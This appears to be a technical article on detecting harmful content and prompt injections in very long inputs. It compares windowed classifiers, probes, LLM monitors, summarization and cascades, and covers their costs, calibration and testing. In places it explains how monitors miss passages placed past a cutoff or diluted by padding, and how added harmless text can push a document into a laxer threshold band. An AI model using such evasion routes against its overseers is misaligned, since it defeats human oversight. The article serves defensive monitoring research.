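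Using longer reference examples for long prompts raised the AUC to 0.722. Scoring the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it further, to 0.828. The mismatch between short examples and long prompts therefore caused more of the loss than the lack of windows did. The activations carried information from earlier in the prompt, so these windows were less isolated than separately scored chunks.

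A second part of kNNGuard read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt but had an AUC of 0.811 with one model's reference examples and 0.758 with the other's. When Ronchetti scored 256-token chunks from the beginning, middle and end of the long prompts, all three worked about equally well. The harmful subject ran through the whole prompt, so truncating it made little difference to detection. A monitor can therefore look reliable on long prompts like these even if it would miss a single harmful passage placed after its cutoff.

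## Does reading the whole document at once solve the problem?

A language model with a large enough input limit can read a long document in one pass and judge whether it contains anything harmful. There are no window edges to cut a passage in two and no window scores to pool. Because the model gives one verdict per document, the chance of a false alarm doesn't have to grow with length. The model can also compare an account number on page 2 with one on page 30, which no rule for pooling separate window scores can do.

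Dilution may still occur inside the model, as it apparently did in the safety models that Chen and colleagues tested. Those were mostly specialised classifiers, and a stronger general-purpose model might do better.

### Gemini models as monitors

Kramár and colleagues tested three Gemini models as well as their own probes. Each model received a fixed instruction followed by the prompt to check, and answered yes or no. The table compares the models with the rolling-means probe on the same short and million-token prompts.

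| Monitor | FPR, short | FPR, long | FNR, short | FNR, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.37% | 55.41% |
| Maximum of rolling means (probe) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

False alarms stayed rare at any length, as the argument for full reading predicts. However, the long harmless prompts were ordinary programming requests. Flash flagged 14% of short, harmless questions about security and Flash Lite flagged 26%, and the study did not include a long version of that test.

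Only Flash Lite missed a larger share of attacks in long prompts than in short ones. Pro missed more attacks than Flash at both lengths, so length doesn't explain its misses. It also flagged only 7% of the harmless security questions, which suggests it applied a narrower definition of an attack. An operator can't correct this by lowering a threshold, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't have one. The operator could reword the instruction instead, but Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts without a significant improvement.

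Length may have reduced Flash's accuracy too. Flash missed the same share of short attacks as the probe, but it missed 14 of the 231 long attacks, while the probe missed 7. A gap that small could be due to chance. Even reading the whole document, Flash did no better than the probe on these attacks, and the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

These models date from 2025, but later models have the same problem. In tests published in May 2026, frontier models used as monitors missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when researchers added long stretches of harmless activity.

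### Why longer inputs are harder

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 language models on simple tasks while changing only the length of the input. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable, because it sells retrieval software, which finds short relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. But it published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

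In the main test, a model had to answer a question using one sentence hidden in a long collection of essays or research papers. Accuracy fell as the collection grew, and it fell faster when the hidden sentence had less in common with the question. This matters for monitors because their instructions name a general category, such as cyberattacks, and a harmful passage may not resemble that description.

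The task became harder still when the text contained near-misses, sentences that resembled the answer but didn't answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, the researchers added sentences about advice from a professor or a high school classmate. One near-miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it more, and the effect grew as the text got longer. A long security manual is full of similar near-misses for a monitor, because it describes attacks in order to prevent them.

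Chroma tried the hidden sentence in 11 positions and found that position made no notable difference. Earlier research had found that models make less use of information in the middle of a long input. The effect of position seems to depend on the model and the task, so a monitor's developer has to measure it.

Length can also reduce accuracy even when the model easily finds the relevant text. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) placed the facts of a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, could recite the facts word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the essays with blank spaces, so distracting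 text can't be the only cause.

The size of this effect varied widely. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 percentage points on four tasks, while Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on one of them. (Claude's published results for two other tasks are identical at every length, which suggests a copying error.) These models are all old now, so the results are better evidence that length alone can matter than of how much it matters today.

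Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first recites the evidence it has found, then answers from a new, shorter prompt containing that evidence. This improved GPT-4o's results on a standard test by up to 4%. A monitor could similarly quote the most suspicious passages and then judge the quotations, but it would still have to find those passages first.

### Newer models find passages better than they follow changes

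Models quickly got better at finding text in very long inputs during 2026. One demanding test, MRCR, requires a model to find a particular request among several similar ones in a long conversation. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% in March with eight similar requests and inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million. According to OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model scored 96.3% between 512,000 and a million tokens and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000.

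Older results are therefore a poor guide to whether the best current models can find a planted passage. But the test prompt specifies exactly which request to look for, whereas a monitor has to recognise harm without being given its wording or told whether the document contains any.

Detecting some harm also requires working something out from the whole text. For example, fraud in a record of hundreds of transfers might be apparent only to a reader who tracks every balance. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) call this state tracking. In one of their tests, a model reads a long list of swaps between cups and has to say where three balls end up. They also tested pattern learning, in which a model has to infer someone's habits or preferences from many examples, much as a monitor might have to recognise slow manipulation.

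The next table shows results for three leading models. Each figure is the number of standard deviations above or below the average across all 30 models and all lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | State tracking, 8,000 | State tracking, 128,000 | Pattern learning, 8,000 | Pattern learning, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
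| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Simple guessing strategies | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

The three models were almost equal at state tracking on short inputs, but far apart at 128,000 tokens. Pattern learning declined much less, but longer inputs should have made it easier by providing more examples. At 512,000 tokens, leading models often did no better than simple guesses on the cups task and two similar ones, even though they were nearly perfect at finding facts.

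Code would make counting and swapping easy, but Yen and colleagues told the models not to use it. A monitor that can write and run a program might therefore do much better on a list of transfers, though code would help less with gradual changes in a conversation's tone. Yen and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, and its high retrieval score doesn't show whether it can follow changes over the same distance.

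Difficulty and length also seem to compound each other. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) covers tasks of 128,000 tokens or more. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on some of the basic versions, but their performance collapsed as the tasks got harder.

### Summarising the parts first

A compromise between windows and full reading is to summarise each part and then judge the summaries together. Anthropic published an account of such a system in February 2025. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how the company monitored customers who let Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing:

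1. A language model reads one interaction, meaning a prompt and Claude's reply, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. It writes a summary of a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and describes the overall pattern of use and its possible harms. It cites representative interactions.
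3. The model assigns a level of harm, which determines which cases staff review. The reviewers check the cited originals and a random sample of others.

The second step can reveal patterns that no single interaction shows. For example, a request to click a button on a website might be part of a software test or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Looking at hundreds of requests from the same user might make it clear which one it is. The summaries also helped Anthropic find harms it hadn't listed in advance, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

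A summary can carry far more information than a score, but the model writing it has to leave some details out. In the supplier file example, a sensible summary of page 2 might mention "payment details" without the account number, and a summary of page 30 might mention only a routine invoice. The final reader then couldn't tell that the account numbers differ.

The risk increases with the number of details that have to survive. If each summary keeps an ordinary-looking detail with probability q, and the harm depends on m such details in different parts, all of them reach the final reader with probability

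q^m.

If q is 80%, this probability is 64% for two details and 51% for three. Developers can raise q only for the kinds of detail they know in advance will matter.

Anthropic's staff judged 96% of a sample of summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. Those are good results for a model from 2024, but they are averages over many kinds of interaction. Most real interactions are harmless, so the share of harmful interactions with an adequate summary could be lower. Sumers and colleagues also note that the quality of second-level summaries is harder to measure because they contain broader inferences.

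Their system doesn't remove the problem of long inputs either, because the first model still reads each interaction whole. To use it on one very long document, a developer would have to split the document into parts, which brings back the window edges. Shorter parts should be easier to summarise accurately, but the second step would then have to recover more connections between parts.

*Paranoid Monitors* found that language models monitoring AI agents rated harmless records as more suspicious than harmful ones at lengths beyond 30,000 tokens. Extracting the facts before judging them corrected this.

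### How much do summaries lose?

AI agents face the same choice during long tasks. Many use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation gets too long. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compared compaction with keeping the full history on six sets of tasks. Compaction changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points, depending on the task and the length limit.

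That suggests summaries lose little, but many of the tasks weren't very long. On two sets of programming tasks, half of the full histories never exceeded about 32,000 tokens, so there was often little for a summary to leave out.

In *EdgeBench* (2026), agents worked on much longer tasks for up to 12 hours. With a million-token context limit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours than it did with a 200,000-token limit, and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. Both versions could save notes and files outside the model's context, but these didn't fully replace direct access to the text.

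Keeping the original text available partly solves the problem. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, and lets GPT-6 Astra search its earlier text when it works as a coding agent. The citations in Anthropic's system similarly help human reviewers find the original text. But the model or reviewer has to suspect a problem before looking up the original, and has no reason to suspect one if the summary omits the only clue.

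This limitation also applies to selective reading, in which a model searches a stored document and opens only the parts it needs. Belcak and colleagues found that selective reading matched or beat full reading on nearly all of their long-input tests, at an estimated cost 4 to 233 times lower. Claude Opus 4.5 gained up to 40 points, probably in part because some documents exceeded its 200,000-token limit. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a much higher limit, gained up to 31 points.

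In these searches, the models read roughly the same amount of text as the documents grew longer, so they read a smaller share of each one. That works well when a question indicates what to look for, but a monitor that has to find any kind of harm would pass pages it had never read. Selective reading is therefore better suited to investigating a suspicious passage than to initial screening.

### The cost of checking 500,000 tokens

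A 500,000-token input splits into 977 non-overlapping windows of 512 tokens, or 1,953 if each window overlaps half of the previous one. At the 11.6 milliseconds per prompt reported for Semalith, the small injection classifier, one graphics card would process them in about 11 or 23 seconds. Belcak and colleagues give a rental price of $3.85 an hour for a high-end card, so the computation would cost one or two cents. This estimate is rough because the Semalith timing may come from a different card and shorter prompts.

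GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so reading a whole 500,000-token document costs $5, and a 1,000-token explanation of the verdict adds five cents. LLM Stats' *MRCR 1M* lists a much cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max, at $0.14 per million input tokens, or seven cents per reading. The model scored 0.787 out of 1 on a million-token version of the retrieval test.

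Suppose the monitor splits the input into 40 parts of 12,500 tokens and writes a 300-token summary of each, so the final judge reads 12,000 tokens. The table assumes that DeepSeek's output costs $1 per million tokens, but this price hardly affects the totals.

| Method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Small classifier, end-to-end windows | $0.01 |
| Small classifier, half-overlapping windows | $0.02 |
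| DeepSeek reads everything | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek summarises, Astra judges | $0.25 |
| Astra reads everything | $5.05 |
| Astra summarises and judges | $5.77 |

Summarising saves money only if a cheaper model does the reading, because a single model doing all the work would still have to read every token and also write the summaries. The better model then receives only the information that the cheaper model includes in its summaries.

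The figure for windows doesn't include the cost of checking false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, it would raise about ten false alarms on a harmless input of this length. An activation probe on the operator's own model could cost even less.

Extra reasoning adds 50 cents to the cost of full reading for every 10,000 tokens Astra writes. An operator running its own model would also pay more for each output token when the input is long. Belcak and colleagues found that generating a token on three open models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a limit of 256,000 tokens as with a limit of 16,000.

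The gap widens when a monitor has to check a conversation or an agent's session as it grows. If it rereads everything after every 5,000 new tokens, a 500,000-token session requires 100 readings and about 25 million tokens of processing, which costs about $250 at Astra's standard input price. Reusing stored computation from earlier readings can reduce that cost, but a windowed monitor avoids rereading because it scores each window only once.

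## How should a monitor for long documents be calibrated and tested?

A small classifier can check a 500,000-token input in windows for about a cent, but the operator must choose a threshold, and the right one depends on the number of windows. The median GovReport document in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* had 1,335 windows. A 1% FPR for a document that long allows false alarms on only about 7.5 harmless windows in a million, according to the earlier formula for the per-window rate.

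Keeping to that budget lowers recall. Suppose window scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless windows and 4 for harmful ones. The table shows how often the monitor catches a document with one harmful window.

| Windows | False alarms allowed per million windows | Threshold | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2.33 | 95% |
| 20 | 502 | 3.29 | 76% |
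| 98 | 103 | 3.71 | 61% |
| 398 | 25 | 4.05 | 48% |
| 1,335 | 7.5 | 4.33 | 37% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. To get back to 95% recall with 1,335 windows, the harmful windows would need an average score of about 6, so a developer would need a better classifier or a second source of evidence. Adding windows reduces recall less when a detector already separates harmful and harmless windows widely. DeFuse, for example, could still have caught 96.8% of injected 2,000-word emails with no false alarms. Recall also improves if a harmful passage falls in several windows. If three windows each had an independent 37% chance of catching the passage, together they would catch it 75% of the time, but overlapping windows share text, so the gain would be smaller.

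### Why extreme thresholds are hard to set

At a false alarm rate of 7.5 per million windows, only one harmless window in 133,000 should score above the threshold. An operator who collected 133,000 harmless windows would therefore expect one such score, which is too few to set the threshold reliably. To estimate the false alarm rate with a relative standard error of about 10%, the operator would need about 100 such scores. That would take about 13 million harmless windows, or every window in 10,000 documents of GovReport length.

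Few developers have that much calibration data. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) set aside about 80,000 human-written documents to calibrate a detector of AI-generated ideas. At its target false-positive rate of 1%, about 800 of those documents score above the threshold. At a rate of 7.5 in a million, the expected number would be 0.6.

Even with unlimited harmless text for calibration, a monitor can't reach its target FPR if too many scores are tied. A retrained version of DeFuse had a 1% target on tool outputs from simulated agent tasks, but 4.5% of the harmless outputs scored at least 0.9999, and no threshold could split them to reach the target. The stricter threshold used instead had an FPR of 0.10%, and attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% with no defence. With a 5% target, which was reachable, attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time.

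The tied outputs may not have been equally suspicious. DeFuse's classifier measures how far a window lies from a decision boundary, then converts this distance to a score between 0 and 1. Large distances all get scores near 1. If that caused the ties, a threshold on the distance itself could separate the outputs.

Language models used as judges have a coarser version of this problem. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two of them for the probability that an email was phishing. Across the whole collection, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different answers and GPT-4o gave 10, while a fine-tuned BERT classifier produced 1,176. With so few distinct scores, an operator has few thresholds to choose from. One threshold for GPT-4o had an FPR of 1.5% and a recall of 88.7%, while a stricter one lowered the FPR to 0.1% but reduced recall to 56.4%.

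Rescaling the scores made no difference for either language model, because the scores kept the same order and the same ties. But when Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary at random and averaged three of them, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105, and recall at an FPR of about 0.5% rose from 28.5% to 73.2%. This takes three times as many queries, and 105 levels are still very few for a budget of 7.5 in a million.

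### Thresholds measured on whole documents

The per-window formula also makes two doubtful assumptions, one of which is that windows raise false alarms independently. If false alarms always came in groups of three, the operator could allow three times as many without falsely flagging more documents, and the threshold for 1,335 windows would be 4.08 instead of 4.33. Recall in the example would then be 47%, ten points higher than with the formula's threshold.

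The other assumption is that harmless windows set off false alarms at the same rate in every kind of text. In DeFuse's test on 100-word texts, windows from Wikipedia set off about 2.4 times as many false alarms as windows from Enron emails. If that ratio held at stricter thresholds, an operator who applied the formula to Enron windows to target a 5% FPR would get about 12% on Wikipedia.

An operator can avoid the independence assumption by running the complete monitor on harmless documents of similar length and setting the threshold from their final scores. This takes no more text than the per-window method, because the 10,000 documents that supply 13 million windows also supply 10,000 document scores. At a 1% false positive rate, about 100 of those scores lie above the threshold.

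Conformal calibration is a way of doing this with a guarantee attached:

1. The operator collects m harmless documents in the same length band as the document to be checked, and runs the monitor on all of them.
2. The operator counts how many of them score at least as high as the new document.
3. The new document's p-value is (1 + count) / (m + 1), and the monitor flags the document if this is at most the target FPR, α.

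With 999 harmless documents and a 1% target, the monitor flags a new document only if nine or fewer of them score at least as high. If the new document is harmless and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. This holds for any pooling rule and any correlation between windows. A 1% target requires at least 99 harmless documents, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value is above 1%.

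An ordinary threshold that just meets the target on the calibration data does not have this guarantee. The search filter in *SearchInject* (2026) uses a threshold that wrongly removed 0.498% of harmless results, against a limit of 0.5%, and the paper warns that the limit may not hold on new samples.

*Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used conformal calibration with length bands for detectors of AI-written text. Longer texts tended to get higher scores, so a single threshold missed short machine-written texts. A max-pooled monitor has the same problem, because long harmless documents raise the threshold applied to short ones.

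*How Short Is Too Short?* compares methods of setting thresholds for such detectors at lengths from 10 to 200 tokens. The table shows the FPR for two of these methods when the target is 5%. The first results column is an average over 300 random splits of the data.

| Detector | Tokens | Threshold for each length | One threshold, set at 200 tokens | One threshold for 10 to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
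| Binoculars | 10 | 5.0% | 29.4% | 10.6% |
| Binoculars | 50 | 5.0% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| Binoculars | 100 | 5.0% | 19.1% | 1.4% |
| Log-likelihood | 10 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Log-likelihood | 50 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Log-likelihood | 100 | 5.0% | 3.4% | 8.3% |

These detectors average their token scores, and the texts are far shorter than the documents that cause problems for a windowed monitor. The results still show that a length band can be too wide. A single threshold for texts of 10 to 100 tokens gave one detector too many false alarms on the shortest texts and the other too many on the longest.

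For a max-pooled monitor, length bands that each cover a doubling in the number of windows are a reasonable choice. When false alarms are rare, the false positive rate (FPR) is roughly proportional to the number of windows, so it roughly doubles across each band. If the FPR averages 1% in a band from N to 2N windows, with lengths spread evenly, it is about 0.7% at the short end and 1.3% at the long end. Covering lengths from 1 to 1,335 windows takes 11 bands, or 11,000 harmless documents at 1,000 per band.

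With fewer calibration documents, the actual false positive rate is less predictable, because the guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets. When *How Short Is Too Short?* simulated a 1% target, the actual rate usually fell between 0.02% and 3.7% with 100 calibration texts, and between 0.5% and 1.8% with 1,000.

The guarantee also applies only to the mixture of text in the calibration set. In the same paper, a log-likelihood threshold for 50-token texts flagged close to 5% of texts on average, but it flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news articles. An operator who knows where a document came from can calibrate each source separately, but this requires collecting more documents.

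Whole-document calibration tolerates differences between new text and the calibration text much better than per-window calibration does. Bista and colleagues show that the FPR is at most α + ε, where α is the target FPR and ε is the share of harmless cases that would have to change to make the two collections alike. With a 1% target for whole documents, a difference of 0.1% raises this limit to 1.1%. If 0.1% of individual windows differ, the limit for each window rises from 7.5 to about 1,000 in a million, and a document of 1,335 independent windows could then have an FPR of 74%.

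Studies outside text monitoring have found similar problems. Choi, Kim and Dubrawski (2026), in *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control*, monitored time series in windows of different lengths. When they calibrated all lengths together, some had too many false alarms and others too few. Calibrating each length separately corrected this. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for industrial equipment that should have raised false alarms on at most 5% of a healthy machine's windows. Calibrated window by window, it averaged 9.8% on machines that it followed until they failed. Calibration on each machine's whole history kept the rate below 5%. That monitor uses earlier windows to judge later ones, so its errors can build on each other, unlike errors on text windows that are scored in isolation.

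Length bands control false alarms, but they don't prevent the loss of recall. They also let anyone move a document into a band with a higher threshold by adding harmless text. *How Short Is Too Short?* proposes that a detector give no verdict at lengths where its recall is too low. The monitor in the example above catches 37% of harmful documents with 1,335 windows, so it could likewise report that it hasn't cleared documents of that length and pass them to another monitor.

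### Letting the first stage raise false alarms

A cascade allows a lower threshold in the first stage, because a false alarm there uses some extra computation but doesn't block anything. Suppose the first stage uses the single-window threshold of 2.33 on all 1,335 windows. It catches 95% of harmful windows and passes on about 13 harmless windows per document, or 1% of the text. To keep the document's FPR at 1%, the second stage can wrongly flag at most about one in 1,330 of the harmless windows it receives. If it also recognises 90% of the harmful ones, the cascade catches 86% of harmful documents, compared with 37% for the first classifier alone. The second stage may do worse than this in practice, because the windows that one classifier misclassifies are often hard for another.

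Kramár and colleagues built a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. It allows prompts whose probe score is at or below τ₁, flags those at or above τ₂, and sends the rest to a Gemini model to judge. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting also beat Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to Flash increased the error, so the probe must have been right about some cases that Flash got wrong.

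The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The cost curves also come from trying many thresholds on the test data, which makes the best points look slightly better than they are.

When some inputs are long, the share of prompts that the first stage passes on can be a misleading measure of how much the second stage reads. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts have 1,000 tokens each and the other ten have 900,000 each. If the first stage passes on eight prompts, all of them long, the second stage receives 8% of the prompts but reads 79% of the tokens. An operator should therefore measure the share of tokens passed on, and set it separately for each length band.

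The upper threshold needs care too. A probe that takes a maximum is more likely to reach τ₂ by accident in a longer prompt, and no second model checks those cases. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the shortcut in the final system of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Every exchange above the probe's threshold goes to a separate classifier, and the final score combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

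A high probe score counts towards the verdict but doesn't decide it on its own. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of what it received, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. That figure includes any real attacks, so false alarms were at most 0.05% of traffic. That limit is an average over all traffic, so the rate for very long conversations could be much higher.

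Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in this system in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found between one and two, so the difference is too small to show that the final system is harder to break. The result does suggest that the large reduction in compute didn't make the system much weaker.

A cascade can't catch attacks that its first stage misses. Its recall is the first stage's recall multiplied by the share of flagged attacks that the second stage also catches. For example, the mean-pooled probe in the Gemini study caught about 1% of long attacks at its chosen threshold. A cascade that used this probe and threshold as its first stage would catch at most about 1% of those attacks, even with a perfect second stage.

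It therefore makes sense to set the first stage's threshold from harmful examples. For their earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the vast majority of attacks from internal testing went on to the second stage. This works as long as future attacks resemble the collected ones in both length and content. Developers need tests with known attacks, because checking a random sample of the documents the first stage clears is a weak safeguard. If one document in 1,000 is harmful and the first stage misses 10% of these, a reviewer would have to check about 10,000 cleared documents to find one miss.

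### A test plan for long documents

Published tests often leave out the part of a monitor that handles length. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluated a detector of prompt injections and jailbreaks on 12,111 samples from 16 public benchmarks. They define a long prompt's score as the maximum over its chunks and explain that the same pipeline scores chunked production traffic. But every test prompt fitted in one chunk, so taking the maximum never changed a score.

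The evaluation was otherwise careful. For example, it used one threshold for all the benchmarks, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. But if harmless chunks raised false alarms as often as those short prompts, a 1% rate per chunk would give a harmless document of 50 independent chunks about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

The test also couldn't show which threshold would suit long documents. In five rounds of training and testing, the best threshold ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, so the choice hardly mattered for single chunks. It could matter a great deal for a harmless document of several hundred chunks, because at least one of its chunks is much more likely to reach 0.20 than 0.65.

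*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that its injected documents had a median length of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206. These lengths rule out truncation as the reason for the detectors' misses, and more papers should publish such figures. Because the documents were so short, the results also provide no evidence about windows or pooling.

A better test starts with harmless documents from the monitor's actual work, at full length and in their original format. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* illustrates why format matters. The table shows recall for three detectors with thresholds meant to give a 1% false positive rate, first on chat-style documents and then on tool outputs from simulated agents.

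| Detector | Recall, chat-style documents | Recall, tool outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7% | 17.6% |
| PIGuard | 40.5% | 1.2% |
| PIShield | 13.4% | 56.6% |

The worst detector on the first test was the best on the second. The tool outputs were about twice as long, with a median of 597 characters, but they were also structured data instead of conversation, which may have mattered more than their length.

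The harmless set should include documents that an existing monitor has flagged by mistake. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed harmless cases aren't a random sample, because an earlier system cleared many of them automatically. A threshold based only on automatically cleared cases would be too low. The set also needs enough documents in each length band. An operator who sees no false alarms in 300 documents can conclude only that the FPR is probably below 1%. Ten false alarms in 1,000 documents give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%.

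Developers can build the harmful set by inserting the same passages into harmless documents of different lengths. The passages should stay the same size as the documents grow, or the test will hide dilution. Scoring each document with and without its passage shows whether the passage or the surrounding text caused the alarm.

A test should vary position and length together. DeFuse's developers found almost no difference between five injection positions, from the beginning of a document to the end, but they compared them only in 100-word documents. In their test of longer documents, the injection was always in the middle. A fuller test would include positions where a window's edge cuts the passage. It would also vary whether the harm is in one passage, in several pieces, or in facts that are harmful only together. Five lengths, three positions and these three ways of spreading the harm make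 45 combinations. With 100 documents for each, the test needs 4,500 harmful documents, and a measured recall of 90% in one combination would have a confidence interval of about 82% to 95%.

Developers should report both error rates separately for each monitor and length band, because averages can hide a monitor that fails on long documents. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language models as monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. When the models had the information they needed, their average accuracy declined smoothly with length. But two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. For a cascade, developers should report the same breakdown for each stage, along with the share of tokens that reaches the second stage.

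Before comparing detectors, developers should choose one window size, stride, pooling rule and treatment of texts that are too long, and use them for every detector. Otherwise a difference in results may come from these settings rather than from the detectors. If a product includes its own pooling rule, developers can also test it with that rule and report the result separately.

Choosing these settings on the test data also inflates the results. Suppose a developer tries ten settings on 100 attacks, and each setting has a true recall of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 86% on average, by luck alone. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because all ten settings are tested on the same attacks. Running the final test on a separate set of documents removes it. The data has to be split by document, not by window, because windows from the same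 document share vocabulary and, if they overlap, text.

Any later change to the classifier, the windows or the pooling rule alters the scores, so the old thresholds no longer apply. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new version, scoring a fresh set of harmless cases with it and resetting the thresholds before deployment.
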